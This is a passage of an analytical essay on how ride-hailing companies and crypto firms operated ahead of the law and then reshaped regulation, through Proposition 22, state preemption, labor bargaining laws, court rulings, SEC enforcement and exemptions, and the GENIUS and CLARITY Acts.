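Supporters of the internet tax ban had to win a vote every few years to keep it, whereas Uber and Lyft put the burden of acting on their opponents by carrying passengers without waiting for an exemption. By the time officials considered enforcing the taxi laws, doing so meant taking away a service that many voters used.

Pollman and Barry (2017) named this approach in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, using the term for ventures whose plans depend heavily on changing the law. Such companies start operating where the law is unclear or against them. Uber could argue that the people who wrote taxi rules had never imagined a smartphone app, but Pollman and Barry observe that the company's main concern is not whether such an argument is correct. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop. In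 Paris, it kept its UberPop service running after a new law made it illegal, and repeatedly paid its drivers' fines.

The company then grows as fast as it can. Uber once cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 percent and paid drivers the difference. It lost money on those rides but gained people who would complain if a city shut it down.

When officials do act, Uber asks its users to oppose them. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed limiting Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that always showed a 25-minute wait and sent users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

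For such a company, a regulator's firm promise not to enforce a law works as well as a repeal. The strategy depends on having customers, though. Pollman and Barry also describe ResponsibleOhio, which spent over $20 million on a failed ballot measure that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow recreational marijuana in the state. The backers couldn't open before getting permission, so they had no customers to rally.

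*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) defends some of this conduct as a source of democratic feedback that scholars have overlooked. The argument has some merit, since a popular service can show that an old rule mostly protects incumbents. But passengers know the price and the wait, and much less about what drivers earn or who pays after a crash. The company also frames the issue when it asks for their support, as the de Blasio button shows.

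### A category of their own

In California, cities regulate taxis and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates cars booked in advance. In November 2012 the commission fined Uber, Lyft and a smaller rival, SideCar, $20,000 each for operating without permits. It then let them keep operating while it wrote new rules, and in September 2013 it created a legal category called the "transportation network company". State law, as quoted in McPeak's *Platform Immunity Redefined*, now defines this as an organization that uses an app to connect passengers "with drivers using a personal vehicle".

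The new category freed the companies from city limits on the number of taxis and from city control of fares. In return they had to get a state permit, check drivers' criminal records, inspect cars, train drivers and carry $1 million of liability insurance for accidents during rides.

The insurance rule had a gap. On December 31, 2013, an Uber driver in San Francisco hit and killed six-year-old Sofia Liu. He had the app on but no passenger, and Uber said its policy did not apply. Ordinary car insurance usually excludes paid driving. In 2014 the legislature required coverage from the moment a driver turns on the app. The following year Uber, Lyft and several large insurers agreed on a model bill for other states. Sofia's death made the gap hard to defend, but the insurers also mattered because they were a wealthy industry that did not want to pay for Uber's accidents.

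The companies also accepted criminal background checks, provided they could run the checks themselves using names and other personal details, but they fought rules that required fingerprints. Prosecutors in San Francisco and Los Angeles sued Uber in December 2014 for misleading passengers about how thorough its checks were, and Uber settled in 2016 for up to $25 million. The prosecutors relied on ordinary false advertising law, so they did not need a new ridesharing law.

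### States against cities

Other states copied the category, and most of them used the same laws to stop cities from setting their own rules. In 2017, the National League of Cities counted 37 states that limited local authority over ridesharing. *Uber State Interference* (2018), a report by the National Employment Law Project, which advocates for workers, says the companies had persuaded "the vast majority of states" to override local rules in about four years.

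There is a reasonable case for statewide rules, because without them a driver who takes a passenger from one suburb to the next might need a license in each. Mobility Lab acknowledges this but argues that states could write sensible rules without preempting local ones, since cities know their own streets better. A statewide minimum that cities could add to would have met most of the companies' complaint about conflicting minimum standards, but the companies usually obtained something closer to a cap on what cities could require.

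The conference paper *Who Governs What?* uses data on all state and local ridesharing rules through 2018 to test whether states overrode city rules in response to a general need for order. Cities, including those that welcomed the services, regulated soon after they arrived. States did not respond to their arrival or adopt statewide versions of popular local policies. They preempted cities when the companies lobbied for it. The companies may have lobbied hardest where they expected to win, so the pattern does not prove that lobbying alone produced the laws, but it does not look like a response to a general need for order.

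In December 2015, Austin's city council decided to phase in fingerprint checks for drivers. Supporters of Uber and Lyft gathered enough signatures to force a public vote on replacing the ordinance, and the companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign. On May 7, 2016, voters kept the city's rules by 56 percent to 44. Both companies stopped service in Austin two days later.

Smaller services moved in, including a local nonprofit called RideAustin. Uber and Lyft took their case to the Texas legislature, which passed a law in 2017 giving the state sole authority over ridesharing. The law required annual background checks but not fingerprints. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 29, overriding the voters' decision after just over a year, and both companies returned to Austin the same day.

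Uber had already accepted fingerprint checks in New York City, where its drivers needed a for-hire license from the city. So it could operate under the requirement, at least in a market it did not want to leave.

### Proposition 22

Neither the new category nor the state overrides settled whether drivers were employees. Unlike independent contractors, employees are entitled to a minimum wage, unemployment insurance, sick leave and workers' compensation, so contractor status is a valuable exemption for a company with hundreds of thousands of drivers.

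In 2018 the California Supreme Court adopted a strict test for classifying workers as contractors, which the legislature wrote into a 2019 law known as AB 5. The company must prove that it does not control how the work is done, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. Uber would have trouble proving the second, since its usual business is selling rides. In October 2020 a state appeals court ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying drivers as contractors.

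The next month voters reversed that result for app-based drivers by passing Proposition 22 with 58.6 percent of the vote. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies had written the measure. They spent $224 million, according to a CalMatters report cited in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*. Opponents raised about $20 million.

Under Proposition 22, drivers are contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular rides, or stop them from working for rivals or in other jobs. The California Supreme Court's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024) describes the measure's safeguards against change. The legislature can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house, so 6 of the 40 senators can block a change. An amendment must also further the measure's purposes, and under the measure's text, no change to the contractor rule does. In practice,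 only another public vote can undo that rule. If a court strikes it down, drivers also lose their benefits under the measure.

Proposition 22 resembles the railroad charters that later legislatures could not repeal. But California's voters can still repeal it by a simple majority, while Georgia's voters could not cancel the Georgia Railroad's tax privilege even by amending their constitution.

### What drivers were promised and what they got

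Proposition 22 guarantees drivers 120 percent of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, adjusted for inflation. It also requires companies to subsidize health insurance for those who drive enough hours and to provide accident insurance that covers medical bills and lost income. But the pay guarantee covers only "engaged time", from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger.

In 2021, when California's minimum wage was $14, the hourly guarantee was $16.80. A driver who was engaged for 40 minutes of an hour and waiting for the other 20 was guaranteed $11.20 for that hour, plus the mileage payment. The driver had to cover gas, repairs and the car's depreciation out of that total.

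Estimates of actual pay differ widely because they count different things. Gridwise, a company that sells data services to gig workers, puts median gross pay for rideshare drivers at $21.92 per hour of driving. Rideshare Drivers United, a California drivers' group, estimates average take-home pay at about $6.20 an hour after waiting time and expenses. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong 2026) reports both figures. The Gridwise figure excludes waiting time and expenses, which make up most of what drivers complain about. The lower estimate comes from a group that campaigned against Proposition 22, and it depends heavily on the value assigned to wear on the car. Even so, a driver could easily earn less than the ordinary minimum wage under the formula. CalMatters reported in 2024 that no state agency was taking responsibility for enforcing the promised benefits.

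Drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) challenged Proposition 22 under a clause of the state constitution that gives the legislature "unlimited" power over workers' compensation. A trial judge struck down the whole measure in 2021, and an appeals court reversed most of that ruling in 2023. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor rule, because the clause does not stop voters from making laws on the same subject. The court left open whether the measure could prevent the legislature from later extending workers' compensation to drivers.

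The appeals court had also struck out a clause of Proposition 22, and its removal turned out to be more useful to drivers. The clause treated any law that let drivers bargain collectively as an amendment, which would have required a seven-eighths vote in each house.

### Bargaining rights in exchange for cheaper insurance

Federal labor law does not cover independent contractors, so a state may write bargaining rules for them. Contractors who agree on prices can violate antitrust law, so drivers needed an exemption before they could bargain together. A 2025 bill, AB 1340, provided both the bargaining rules and the exemption.

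Uber at first opposed the bill, saying it was in "direct conflict with Proposition 22", according to the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Transportation network company drivers* (2025). Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition that August in exchange for state leaders' support for SB 371, a bill the companies had sponsored. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom, Pro Tem McGuire, Speaker Rivas announce support for legislation* (2025) presented the two bills as a single agreement, and both became law.

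SB 371 cut the required insurance for crashes caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. A passenger with $400,000 of injuries caused by an uninsured driver could once recover all of it from this policy, and can now recover $60,000. The companies said the old requirement raised fares. Drivers gained bargaining rights, but the lower coverage leaves some injured people, including drivers, with less compensation.

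Under the bargaining law, a union can win recognition with signatures from 30 percent of active drivers, and it then represents every rideshare driver in the state. The companies must negotiate over pay, benefits and the removal of drivers from the app. If talks on a first contract fail, either side can ask for mediation and then arbitration. State regulators certified the California Gig Workers Union on September 9, 2026 (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*), but it has no contract yet. Rideshare Drivers United's *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) warned that drivers would need much more than bargaining to improve their conditions.

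Fong asks whether unions are legitimizing the companies' business model by accepting contractor status. British Columbia instead reclassified platform workers as employees first. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionized, and in April 2026 they won the first such contract in North America. They are few compared with California's 800,000 drivers, but their bargaining adds to employee protections that California's drivers lack.

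### New York and Massachusetts

Three years after Uber defeated de Blasio's plan, New York's city council passed a stronger one. In August 2018 it froze most new for-hire vehicle licenses for a year, and the city later extended the cap. The council also ordered a minimum pay rule for app drivers. By then the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000. Taxi drivers who had borrowed heavily to buy licenses were ruined, and several drivers had killed themselves. A study for the city found that 85 percent of app drivers earned less than the proposed minimum.

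New York's formula for minimum pay compensates drivers for waiting time. It adds up per-mile and per-minute pay for a trip, then divides the total by the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers. When the rule began in 2019, the rates were 63.1 cents a mile and 28.7 cents a minute, and the share was 58 percent. A 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles came to $13.34, and dividing by 0.58 raised the minimum to $23. California's guarantee for the same trip in 2021, leaving out the drive to the passenger, was $10.65 at the state minimum wage. New York drivers have higher costs, but most of the gap comes from how the two rules treat time without a passenger.

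The city could do this because New York State left the city's licensing system in place when it legalized ridesharing upstate in 2017. Without a new fight in the state capital, Uber could not bypass the city council as it had in Texas.

In Massachusetts, the companies tried to pass a measure like Proposition 22. The state's attorney general had sued Uber and Lyft in 2020 for misclassifying drivers. In 2022 the highest court kept the companies' measure off the ballot because it combined unrelated subjects. They were preparing another when they settled the lawsuit in June 2024. They agreed to pay $175 million and guarantee drivers at least $32.50 for each hour spent on trips, and they dropped the measure. Drivers remained contractors, but voters gave them bargaining rights that November.

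### Rulings in Europe

National governments in the European Union have limited power to restrict online services, so Uber argued there that it was only a technology company. A taxi association in Barcelona challenged Uber, and in December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the company provided a transport service, because it exercised "decisive influence" over the conditions under which drivers worked and set the maximum fare. National governments could therefore apply their transport laws to it. Uber still operates in Spain, with licensed drivers.

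In February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Uber BV v Aslam* that the drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The judges pointed out that Uber set the fares and contract terms, penalized drivers who turned down too many rides, managed them through ratings, and kept them from building relationships with passengers. They held that the wording of Uber's contract could not settle the matter, because the law exists to protect people who have little power over their contracts. The court counted time spent logged in and ready for work as working time. Uber then agreed to pay its 70,000 British drivers the minimum wage, but only from when they accepted a trip.

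The EU's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, creates a presumption that a platform employs its workers if the facts show that it controls and directs them, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put this into national law. Governments rejected a single list of criteria, so each country decides which facts are enough, and the directive's effect may vary widely.

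### Why the results differed

Collier, Dubal and Carter compare how Uber fared in American cities, state legislatures and courts in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*. They found that Uber disregarded the existing taxi rules, and governments then wrote separate rules for it instead of deregulating taxis. Customers and drivers had little power and depended on the companies, the taxi industry or lawyers to represent them. Uber represented customers very effectively. Drivers shared fewer interests with the company, so disputes about their employment status went to court, where they had won little by 2018.

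The same year, the political scientist Kathleen Thelen compared responses to Uber in the United States, Germany and Sweden. In Germany, taxi companies, public transport operators and local officials united to defend the licensing system, and a court banned UberPop nationwide in 2015. Sweden had deregulated taxis decades earlier, so the dispute was mostly about whether drivers paid their taxes. In the United States, Uber could present itself as the consumer's ally against a taxi monopoly. Thelen concludes that the first issue to cause conflict determined who took sides.

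Her explanation works well for the early years, but it does not explain why New York changed its position between 2015 and 2018, or why California's legislature turned against the companies in 2019. In both places, drivers had become a visible group with a separate complaint. The outcome then depended on whether the companies could take the dispute elsewhere. In Texas they could go to the state legislature, and in California they could go to the voters. After they lost in court in Britain, they could not turn to a ballot measure, and Parliament did not step in to help them.

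Werbach's prediction that such firms would come to welcome government was about half right. Uber and Lyft welcomed state permits and a single set of rules, much as online retailers had welcomed a ban on certain taxes, but they resisted most rules that raised what they had to pay drivers.

### Passengers who sue

Contractor status also affects who pays when a driver harms someone, since companies are usually liable for an employee's carelessness but not a contractor's. Uber has tried Section 230 as a defense, though McPeak argues that a company that sets fares, screens drivers and takes a cut of each ride is more like the drivers' business partner than a message board.

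In August 2023 an Uber driver stopped beside a California freeway because a passenger was vomiting. The passenger's friend, Emily Normandin-Parker, who was 23 and drunk, wandered into traffic and was killed. Uber argued that Proposition 22 protected it from liability for the driver's conduct. The arbitrator, a retired judge, disagreed and awarded Normandin-Parker's parents $40 million (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway*). He noted that the main voter materials had not mentioned the companies' liability. Uber says he was wrong, and an arbitrator's decision does not bind other judges. But the measure's text supports him. Its rule that drivers are not employees or agents applies only to their "relationship with a network company", which does not obviously cover the company's duties to a passenger.

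Since 2023, a Texas statute has largely shielded ridesharing companies from liability for their drivers' conduct unless the company itself was grossly negligent.

The largest group of cases concerns sexual assault. Verus' *Updates From the Consolidated MDL* puts the number pending in federal court at nearly 4,000. Juries have reached quite different results:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| California state court, 2025 | Uber was negligent, but its negligence was not a substantial cause of the assault |
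| Federal jury in Arizona, February 2026 | Uber was not negligent but was responsible for the driver; $8.5 million |
| Federal case in North Carolina | $5,000 |

The Arizona verdict could matter most if it survives, because most Uber passengers could make the same argument. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Trial Loss Shows Competing Liability Paths in Assault Suits* (2026) reported that the jury rejected claims about Uber's safety standards and app design, but found that the driver was Uber's "apparent agent". Under that theory, a company can be liable because a passenger reasonably believed that the driver was acting for it, whatever its contract with the driver says.

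A lawyer for Uber said she hoped the verdicts would bring plaintiffs' demands into "the realm of reality" (Bloomberg Tax's *Uber Lawyers Unfazed After Passenger Sexual Assault Verdicts*). Uber settled the third federal test case this fall with the plaintiff, a Texas woman, just before opening statements (Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*).

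## Crypto: from refused safe harbors to statutes

Like Uber, crypto companies often opened for business before anyone had settled which laws covered them, but at first they had less success. Uber's opponents were mostly city officials, whom a state legislature could overrule. Crypto's main obstacle was the SEC, and only Congress, the courts or new commissioners could change its approach. For more than a decade the industry mostly failed to get the lighter treatment it asked for. Since January 2025 it has won substantial relief, more from regulators than from Congress.

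### Two early rules

In March 2013, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering law, issued guidance on how existing rules applied to virtual currency (FinCEN 2013). People who only used it had no new duties. A business that exchanged it for dollars or other virtual currency generally counted as a money transmitter. Such a business had to register and meet anti-money-laundering requirements unless an exception applied (JD Supra). In 2015, FinCEN fined Ripple, the company behind the XRP token, $700,000 for selling tokens without registering.

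That June, New York's financial regulator went further and required a license, known as the BitLicense, for most crypto businesses serving New Yorkers. License holders needed enough capital, a cybersecurity program and detailed customer records, and had to get approval before launching a materially new product. Kraken, Bitfinex and several other exchanges left the state that summer instead of applying. Coinbase, which became the largest American exchange, applied and received its license in January 2017.

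### When a token is a security

More money depended on whether selling a token meant selling a security. If it did, the SEC's registration rules applied to the sale and to later trading.

Whether a crypto token is a security depends on a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Howey*, about a Florida company that sold plots of orange grove and offered to tend the trees for the buyers. The Court treated this as an "investment contract", one of the kinds of security listed in the law. Morrison (2018), in *ICOs*, describes the test as an investment of money in a common enterprise with an expectation of profit from the efforts of others.

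Suppose a startup sells tokens to pay programmers to build a network, and buyers hope the tokens will rise in price once it works. That looks much like the orange grove. Bitcoin is different because no company is responsible for making it valuable. Most tokens fall somewhere between the two, and where they fall can change as their networks grow.

William Hinman, who ran the SEC's corporate finance division, said in a speech on June 14, 2018 that neither Bitcoin nor Ether, then the two best-known cryptocurrencies, was a security. The D&O Diary (2018) called the speech remarkably direct. According to Latham & Watkins (2018), he reasoned that a token that started as a security could stop being one if it was used to buy goods or services on a sufficiently decentralized network.

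Ether's backers had raised money by selling it in advance in 2014, and Hinman reached his conclusion "putting aside the fundraising that accompanied the creation of Ether". One official's speech gave a very large market something close to an exemption, but it did not bind the commission, and other token companies could not tell how decentralized they had to be to get the same treatment.

### Peirce's three-year safe harbor

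Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, thought the law put startups in an impossible position, because a network could not become decentralized until many people held its tokens, but the company could not hand out tokens freely while they might be securities. In November 2019 she suggested a grace period of two to three years, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2019). She published a full draft in February 2020 (Peirce, *SEC Commissioner Peirce Offers Proposal to Fill Gap Between Regulation and Decentralization*).

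The draft exempted token sales from registration for three years from the first sale. Platforms that traded the tokens would not count as exchanges, brokers or dealers under securities law. State registration rules would not apply either. In return, the developers had to:

- intend to make the network decentralized or functional within three years, and make reasonable efforts to do so
- publish the source code, the token supply, their development plan, and the name and token holdings of each team member, and report whenever a member sold 5 percent of those holdings
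- sell the tokens so that people could use or build the network, not as disguised shares or debt
- try to make the tokens easy to trade, using platforms that complied with money-laundering and consumer-protection law
- notify the SEC within 15 days of the first sale.

Federal and state officials could still sue over fraud, and people with certain past securities violations could not use the safe harbor. Peirce did not want to punish a team that worked honestly on a network and failed.

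The draft would have made buyers much better informed than in the 2017 boom. But it put no limit on how much money a team could raise, and its test for a finished network was easy to pass. A network could pass by being decentralized, meaning that no person or group could control it, or by being "functional". One way to be functional was to let holders use the token to send and store value, which almost any traded token does on its first day.

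Peirce acknowledged that, as one of five commissioners, she could not write rules alone. She revised the draft in 2021, but the commission never proposed it. That October her Democratic colleague Caroline Crenshaw (2021) told the industry that more than eighty years of securities regulation had been a success, and that before the SEC existed, ordinary investors had often faced fraud and undisclosed risks.

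### Ripple, Coinbase and FTX

The SEC sued over unregistered token sales instead of writing new rules for tokens. In December 2020 it accused Ripple of raising more than $1.3 billion through unregistered sales of XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had broken the law in selling about $728 million of XRP to large institutions, because they knew their money went to Ripple and expected it to raise the token's value. She held that Ripple's sales on public exchanges were legal because those buyers could not tell whether they were paying Ripple or another seller. The result was odd, since securities law exists mainly to protect small investors. Later that month Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same courthouse, rejected her distinction in a different case. Ripple eventually paid $125 million.

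Coinbase began trading on the Nasdaq in April 2021, after filing a prospectus with the SEC that described its business. In July 2022, Coinbase asked the SEC to write rules for digital assets. The SEC had not answered by June 2023, when it sued Coinbase for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. The SEC refused the request for rules that December. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal.

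FTX, a rival exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022 owing customers about $8 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use their deposits, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had been one of the industry's most prominent lobbyists and had supported a Senate bill that would have put much of crypto trading under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which mainly oversees futures markets. The bill stalled when FTX collapsed.

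Critics cited FTX as proof that crypto needed the ordinary rules, which require brokers to keep customers' money separate from their own. The industry replied that FTX had run its main exchange from the Bahamas and that the SEC had been pursuing American companies instead. The rules would have prohibited what Bankman-Fried did, but the unclear division of authority between American agencies gave companies a reason to operate abroad.

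Some of the industry's gains came before the change of administration. In August 2023 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily in rejecting a fund that would hold Bitcoin, and the commission approved several such funds in January 2024, more than ten years after the first application. In May 2024 the House passed a bill dividing oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, with 71 Democrats in favor, but the Senate did not take it up.

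### What the campaign money bought

Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money for Fairshake, a political committee that could spend unlimited amounts on elections. According to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The American Prospect, the industry spent $133 million on congressional races in the 2024 cycle. About $40 million of this went to defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Fairshake also spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Its advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, and AI investors later copied the approach.

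Brown and Porter both lost, but that does not show that the money decided either race. Any Democrat would have struggled in Brown's state, which Donald Trump carried by eleven points, and Brown lost by less than four. Porter finished third, far behind the winner. Nearly all the candidates Fairshake supported won, but Davis-Diver argues that the industry mostly backs people who would have won anyway.

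The spending may have worked mainly as a threat. Few voters cared about crypto law, so a member of Congress had little to gain by opposing the industry, and doing so could attract millions of dollars of hostile advertising. In June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for the industry's stablecoin bill. Some of them had favored such a law before 2024, so the votes don't prove that the threat changed anyone's mind.

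The threat did not work in September 2026, when no Democratic senator voted to advance the industry's next bill. Davis-Diver puts the industry's midterm spending by then at $206 million, more than any other corporate interest's.

### The SEC stops suing

Trump's appointees began changing the SEC's approach within a day of his inauguration in January 2025. The acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a crypto task force led by Peirce. On February 27 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. It dropped its cases against Kraken and Binance, the world's largest exchange, over the next three months and closed investigations of several other companies. In April the Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team.

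The SEC said it had dropped the Coinbase case to help it reform its policy, not because it had judged the merits. Neither Congress nor the commission had changed the law that Coinbase was accused of breaking. A judge had ruled in March 2024 that most of the case could go ahead.

This kind of exemption takes effect immediately and covers a whole industry, but a later commission can still seek penalties for violations up to five years old. A company that relied on the SEC's tolerance in 2026 could therefore face a lawsuit in 2030. It would argue that the government had led it to think its conduct was lawful, and a judge might agree. Coinbase and Kraken have better protection for their past conduct because the SEC agreed never to bring the same claims again.

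State officials can also sue. Oregon's attorney general brought a securities case against Coinbase in April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its own, and said that states had to fill the gap. This helps explain why the industry wanted federal law to override state registration rules. In 2020, Peirce had considered drafting her safe harbor as a promise not to sue, but noted that a rule would be "more durable" and would make clear that state registration laws did not apply.

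### The repealed tax rule

In December 2024, shortly before President Biden left office, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finalized a rule for decentralized exchanges, where people trade directly through software and no company holds their money. The rule treated the operators of websites that give access to this software as brokers, so they would have had to report customers' sales to the IRS from 2027, as stockbrokers do.

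The industry argued that these operators never handled customers' assets and often did not know who the customers were. Congress voted to repeal the rule, by 292 to 132 in the House and 70 to 28 in the Senate, and Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. Congressional estimators expected the repeal to cost the Treasury about $3.9 billion over ten years. Traders still owe the tax, just as online shoppers owed sales tax when sellers did not collect it.

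Congress repealed the IRS rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the IRS cannot issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorizes it. A future administration, by contrast, can sue a crypto exchange without Congress's approval. Companies such as Coinbase, which hold their customers' assets, must still report to the IRS.

### The GENIUS Act

A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer typically sells each token for a dollar and promises to buy it back at the same price, but it may not have the money to do so. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on trading software instead of reserves, collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion in TerraUSD and a linked token. The GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law that Trump signed on July 18, 2025, takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

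| Duties on issuers | Relief for issuers |
|---|---|
| Get approval from a federal or state regulator | Approved stablecoins are neither securities nor commodities |
| Hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for each dollar issued | Capital rules that are lighter than a bank's |
| Publish the reserves monthly, with an accountant's check | No state license needed for federally approved issuers |
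| Follow money-laundering law and be able to freeze tokens | State supervision available to issuers with up to $10 billion outstanding |
| Pay token holders ahead of other creditors in a bankruptcy | |
| Pay no interest to holders | |

A stablecoin issuer with $1 billion of tokens outstanding must hold $1 billion of safe assets. At 4 percent interest, these earn $40 million a year, and the ban on paying holders interest lets the issuer keep all of it. Banks wanted the ban because stablecoins that paid interest would compete with their deposits. The ban covers the issuer but does not clearly cover an exchange, such as Coinbase, that pays customers "rewards" for holding stablecoins.

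The act overrides some state rules and sets a minimum standard for others. New York cannot demand a BitLicense from an issuer that a federal regulator has approved, although the state's general consumer-protection laws still apply. An issuer below the $10 billion limit may choose state supervision, but only if a federal committee finds that the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Once it grows past the limit, it must normally move to federal oversight or stop issuing new tokens.

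John Thune, the Senate majority leader, described the act as a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). It is still stricter than what most issuers faced before, because no federal law had set reserve requirements for stablecoins. Critics objected that holders have no deposit insurance and that reserves held in banks can become inaccessible. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserves were in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. The act gives holders priority in bankruptcy, but this would help them only after a long legal process.

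### The CLARITY Act

The day before Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the House passed the broader CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134. The bill would treat most tokens as "digital commodities" and give the CFTC authority over trading in them, while leaving the SEC in charge of the original fundraising. Exchanges would have to register with the CFTC, keep customers' assets apart from their own and disclose information about the tokens they list, which are the kinds of requirements that address what went wrong at FTX.

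The relief goes mostly to companies that issue tokens. Under the House version, a company could raise up to $75 million in a year without SEC registration if it intended its network to become "mature", meaning free of any one group's control, within four years. The company would certify the network's maturity itself, and the SEC would have 60 days to object. The bill would also override state registration requirements for these tokens. This is recognizably Peirce's proposal with a cap on fundraising, a longer deadline and no general option for a network to qualify just by being functional.

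The Senate wrote its own version, which grew to more than 600 pages. On September 15, 2026, a motion to take it up failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no. One of the four, Thom Tillis, did so only for procedural reasons. Davis-Diver reports that the other three were worried about lending by community banks.

The Democrats' main public objection concerned the president. They said the bill's ethics rules were too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*. Trump had made $1.4 billion from crypto in the previous year, and progressives led by Elizabeth Warren argued that the bill would help him make more. Sledge (2026), in *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill*, reports that Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, one of the industry's strongest Democratic supporters, urged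 colleagues to advance the bill hours before voting against it. The industry's alliance with Trump had given it friendly regulators, but it also turned the vote on a technical bill into a vote about his business.

The bill dies if the Senate does not pass it before January 3, 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses begins. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported in mid-November that Senator Cynthia Lummis was still pushing for it and said the text closed a loophole that Democrats had raised. Joseph Chalom, who runs the crypto company Sharplink, expects no progress until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026).

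### What the SEC did without Congress

In March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation that sorted crypto assets into five categories and explained when a token sale starts and stops being an investment contract, according to Quinn Emanuel's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*. On August 18 it proposed rules based on that interpretation. Its own summary, SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets*, describes two exemptions from registration and a safe harbor:

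| Proposed rule | Limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Startup exemption | $5 million over up to four years, once only | Public filings at the start and end; written disclosures to investors |
| Fundraising exemption, lower tier | $20 million in 12 months | Public filings, financial statements and regular reports |
| Fundraising exemption, upper tier | $75 million in 12 months | The same, with audited financial statements |
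| Investment contract safe harbor | No dollar limit | The issuer has finished or permanently stopped the work it promised, and certifies this publicly |

A startup could sell $5 million of tokens, spend four years building its network, and then certify that it had done what it promised. The token would no longer be subject to an investment contract, so people could trade it without the securities rules. A company that gave up could also qualify, because the wording covers an issuer that has "permanently ceased" its work. Its buyers could still sue for fraud, but they would stop receiving information when they might want to know what went wrong.

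The proposal would override state registration requirements but leave states free to prosecute fraud. In *Atkins*, Randall (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, blaming "an activist SEC weaponized against this asset class" for driving companies abroad. Public comments were due on October 20. The proposal has no effect unless the SEC adopts a final rule, according to ACA, a compliance consultancy.

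One exemption is already in force, under an order the SEC issued on September 17, two days after the Senate vote. It covers "tokenized" shares, which are ordinary listed shares recorded on a blockchain. Some platforms trade these through an automated market maker, software that buys and sells from a pool of assets at prices set by a formula, and would normally count as exchanges. According to WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026), the order frees qualifying platforms from the definition of "exchange" for five years, and frees some firms that supply the pools from the definition of "dealer". Only approved users may trade, and each token must carry the same rights as the share, so tokens that merely track a share's price do not qualify.

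Atkins called the order an interim step after Congress failed to act. Uyeda cited money market funds and exchange-traded funds, which also started with SEC exemptions and later became ordinary investments. In early December, CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reported that Atkins wanted staff to begin writing permanent rules in the coming months.

A final rule would be harder to undo than an order or a dropped lawsuit, because a later commission would have to propose a repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. A statute would be even harder to undo, and Sullivan & Cromwell quotes Atkins as saying that legislation remains necessary for "future-proofed" rules. According to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026), banks deciding how much to invest now care more about whether the rules will last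 than about getting permission, because new administrations and judges can change agency rules.

### Clear rules or weaker ones

The industry says it wanted regulation all along. "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated," said Ryan VanGrack of Coinbase before the Senate vote, in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). There is good evidence that the old rules were unclear. An SEC official had cleared Ether in a speech, two judges in the same courthouse disagreed within weeks about the same kind of sale, and Coinbase asked for rules almost a year before the SEC sued it. Peirce pointed out in 2020 that nobody had yet completed a registered token offering in the United States.

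But the industry also opposed some rules that were clear. The IRS rule specified exactly what website operators had to report, and companies lobbied to repeal it. The BitLicense requirements were clear enough for Kraken to calculate that a license was not worth the cost. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support from a Senate draft of the CLARITY Act, partly because of limits on stablecoin rewards, and its chief executive said having no bill would be better than having a bad one. The companies wanted rules that were both clear and cheap to comply with.

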